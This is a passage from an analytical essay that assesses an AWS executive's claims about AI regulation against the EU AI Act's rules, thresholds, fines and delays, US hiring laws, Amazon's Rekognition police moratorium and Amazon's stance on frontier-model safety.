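Legislators did have to anticipate the harm, and they missed at least one. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images, spread so widely that the European Union added a ban in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026). Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market systems intended to make such images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not market a system that foreseeably produces this material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation lists examples,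 such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but doesn't require any particular one. Safeguards must match the state of the art, so the standard can rise without another amendment. Wynn's approach worked well here once legislators knew what to ban.

A law that regulates only uses works less well for general-purpose models, such as those AWS offers through Bedrock. These models have no single use, so the law would mostly miss their developers. The EU AI Act gives these developers separate duties, including documentation and a public summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

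A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If better methods later produce an equally capable model with half the computation, that model will fall under the threshold but be no safer.

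This is the kind of ageing Wynn warned about, and the drafters expected it. The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The threshold also has an advantage over a rule about harm, because a developer can calculate the computation before anyone uses the model. The developers it identifies must then address harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks their duties cover. Wynn's preference for rules about harms is therefore good advice about what a law should require, but it is less help in deciding which developers the law should cover.

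Durable rules can also take longer to put into practice. The duties for general-purpose models, most of which legislators added late, have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were in the first draft but will not apply until December 2027, more than six years after the proposal. According to the July 2026 regulation, the causes were late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to oversee compliance. Wynn had attributed slow regulation to consensus and voting, but much of this delay came after the vote. Experts have to work out what a broad rule, such as a requirement that training data be representative, means for each kind of product.

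American measures have focused more on the models themselves. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable ones, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In June 2026, the federal government went further and restricted particular models made by Anthropic, an AI developer in which Amazon is a major investor. The US News article *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reports that before the restrictions, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials.

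The restriction applied to Anthropic's latest models, so it is a counterexample to Wynn's "ever". But other developers can learn little about what they must do from a restriction on particular models. A government can keep up with the technology this way if it is willing to be unpredictable, but that unpredictability would make it harder for AWS's customers to plan.

### What misuse can cost

Wynn also told MENA Tech that irresponsible use of AI can have financial costs and that these are increasing. She mentioned the EU AI Act's penalties and some US states' rules on automated hiring decisions, without giving amounts. *Article 99* and *Article 101* of the EU AI Act set the maximum fines below. For large companies, the limit is the fixed sum or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

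| Rules | Maximum fine | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | Since February 2025; the nudification ban since December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2025; the EU's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 |
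| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% | From August 2028 |

Giving authorities false or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If the retailer in the earlier hiring example had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €60 million. A small business with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000.

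When Wynn spoke, the hiring rules were due to apply in August 2026. The July amendment gave companies another sixteen months. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) points out that the amendment did not stop the enforcement and transparency rules due that August, and National Law Review warns organisations not to treat it as a broad pause.

The amendment loosened the law in other ways. A private company that puts a hiring tool into service before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the tool's design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though many will need to update their tools before long. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff, and Wynn considers such training one of the foundations of responsible AI. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have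 to take measures to support that understanding.

Enforcement is uneven too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendment, found that several EU countries had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Wynn took the new laws as a sign that regulators were "prepared to impose real costs on misuse". The size of the fines shows that legislators were prepared to allow such penalties, but regulators also need staff and the will to use their powers.

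Her statements about the American states were better supported. California's rules on automated hiring tools had taken effect two months before the interview, and a similar Illinois law followed on 1 January 2026. Both build on older discrimination law. An employer can be liable if its software unfairly rejects women, much as if a manager had rejected them, and California also requires employers to keep records of the decisions for four years. European applicants can likewise use existing discrimination law without waiting for December 2027. A company deciding whether to test a hiring tool should probably consider these older laws first.

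### The police moratorium

When MENA Tech asked where she would draw the line, Wynn said that AI should not do something just because it can. She gave the example of a moratorium on certain police uses of computer vision: "We decided that the risk and potential for misuse outweighed the benefits." She did not name the product, but the description fits Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition, whose face-matching feature was the subject of an AI Service Card described earlier.

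Police had used Amazon's facial recognition technology to identify suspects. A photograph with Courthouse News' report shows a sheriff's deputy in Oregon demonstrating how investigators searched past mug shots for a face from a surveillance camera. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling the technology to police, then led a campaign to stop the sales. Some Amazon employees joined the pressure, which the company resisted for two years.

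On 10 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would ban police use of its facial recognition technology for a year to give Congress time to regulate it. IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements the same week. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU welcomed Amazon's decision but noted how long it had taken (ACLU, 2020). Other campaigners called the ban a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Congress did not pass a law within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. The ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed the extension, and one of the ACLU's lawyers said that the threats were the same as a year before.

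In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon described the moratorium as covering police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing people, and the moratorium does not cover Rekognition's other features, such as recognising objects in a video.

This mattered in early 2024, when a US Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. In 2020, Amazon had not answered questions about whether the ban included federal agencies. Now it told Computer Weekly that nothing in the list indicated a violation, and it pointed to the limits in its terms of service. The Justice Department had described a project to find things like weapons and nudity in images, which would be consistent with Amazon's answer. But the public could not check how the FBI was using the service, and many people who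 heard in 2020 that Amazon had banned police use would not have expected the FBI to become a customer.

Charles Forrest, a former employee, challenged Amazon more directly in a British lawsuit. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports his allegation that Amazon broke the moratorium by selling face recognition to UK police. Amazon denied this and said it did not let police use the face comparison feature. The allegation is weak evidence that Amazon broke its promise, but it shows how difficult the promise is to verify, since outsiders mostly have to rely on leaked documents, government disclosures or the company's word.

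The moratorium worked better as self-governance than many critics expected in 2020. Amazon gave up some sales, kept the ban after public attention had faded, and wrote it into terms that bind customers. The moratorium also shows that responsibility sometimes does slow a product down, contrary to what Wynn told Ragan. But Wynn leaves out the two years of pressure and makes the decision sound more independent of government than it was. Amazon had presented the ban as a way to give Congress time, and its spokesperson was still asking for regulation when the FBI project became public. Police can also buy face recognition from specialist companies that made no such promise, and only a law can stop those companies from selling it.

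### Her colleagues and Amazon's own position

In 2022, three years before the MENA Tech interview, Wynn's colleague Nicole Foster wrote that any regulation must separate high-risk uses of AI from the great majority, which she said posed little or no risk. Foster was mainly concerned with how much AI the law should leave unregulated, while Wynn was concerned with how long a rule would stay useful. One can agree with Wynn and still think that Foster counts too many uses as low-risk.

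Sasha Rubel, who leads AWS's AI policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, has argued more openly for lighter rules. Also at re:Invent 2025, she told ITPro in *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites* that governments needed to simplify their rules and align them internationally. She compared overregulation to a nineteenth-century British law that made someone walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag, saying that both lose the benefits of a technology to prevent every possible misuse.

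The AWS-commissioned survey mentioned earlier, which found widespread confusion about the EU AI Act, was part of her case. It also found that companies unsure about compliance typically invest up to 30% less in technology. The uncertainty may not cause the lower investment, since a company with a small technology budget may also have nobody to study the law. Clearer guidance might help such companies as much as fewer duties would. By April 2026 Rubel was telling AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) that AI development "is outpacing regulatory frameworks", much as Wynn had said, though Wynn had not gone on to ask for simpler rules in the MENA Tech interview.

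Amazon took a position on the most advanced models in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon wanted companies to release models only when they were safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown. An Amazon spokesperson expected the industry to work with governments on the right protections.

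Amazon has a large financial stake in this question. In *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*, 李 (2026) reported for a Chinese news service that the company has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS in the next ten years. A slowdown could reduce demand for the computing power that AWS sells to Anthropic and many others, though Amazon may also have rejected a slowdown on its merits. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued in November that safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI.

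These are the company's positions, and Wynn's published interviews do not show whether she shares them. Amazon's September statement is also much vaguer than the moratorium she chose as her example. The moratorium covers a specific feature, group of customers and use, so an outsider with access to the facts could tell whether Amazon had broken it. A promise to release models when they are "ready and safe to use" lets Amazon decide what counts as safe.
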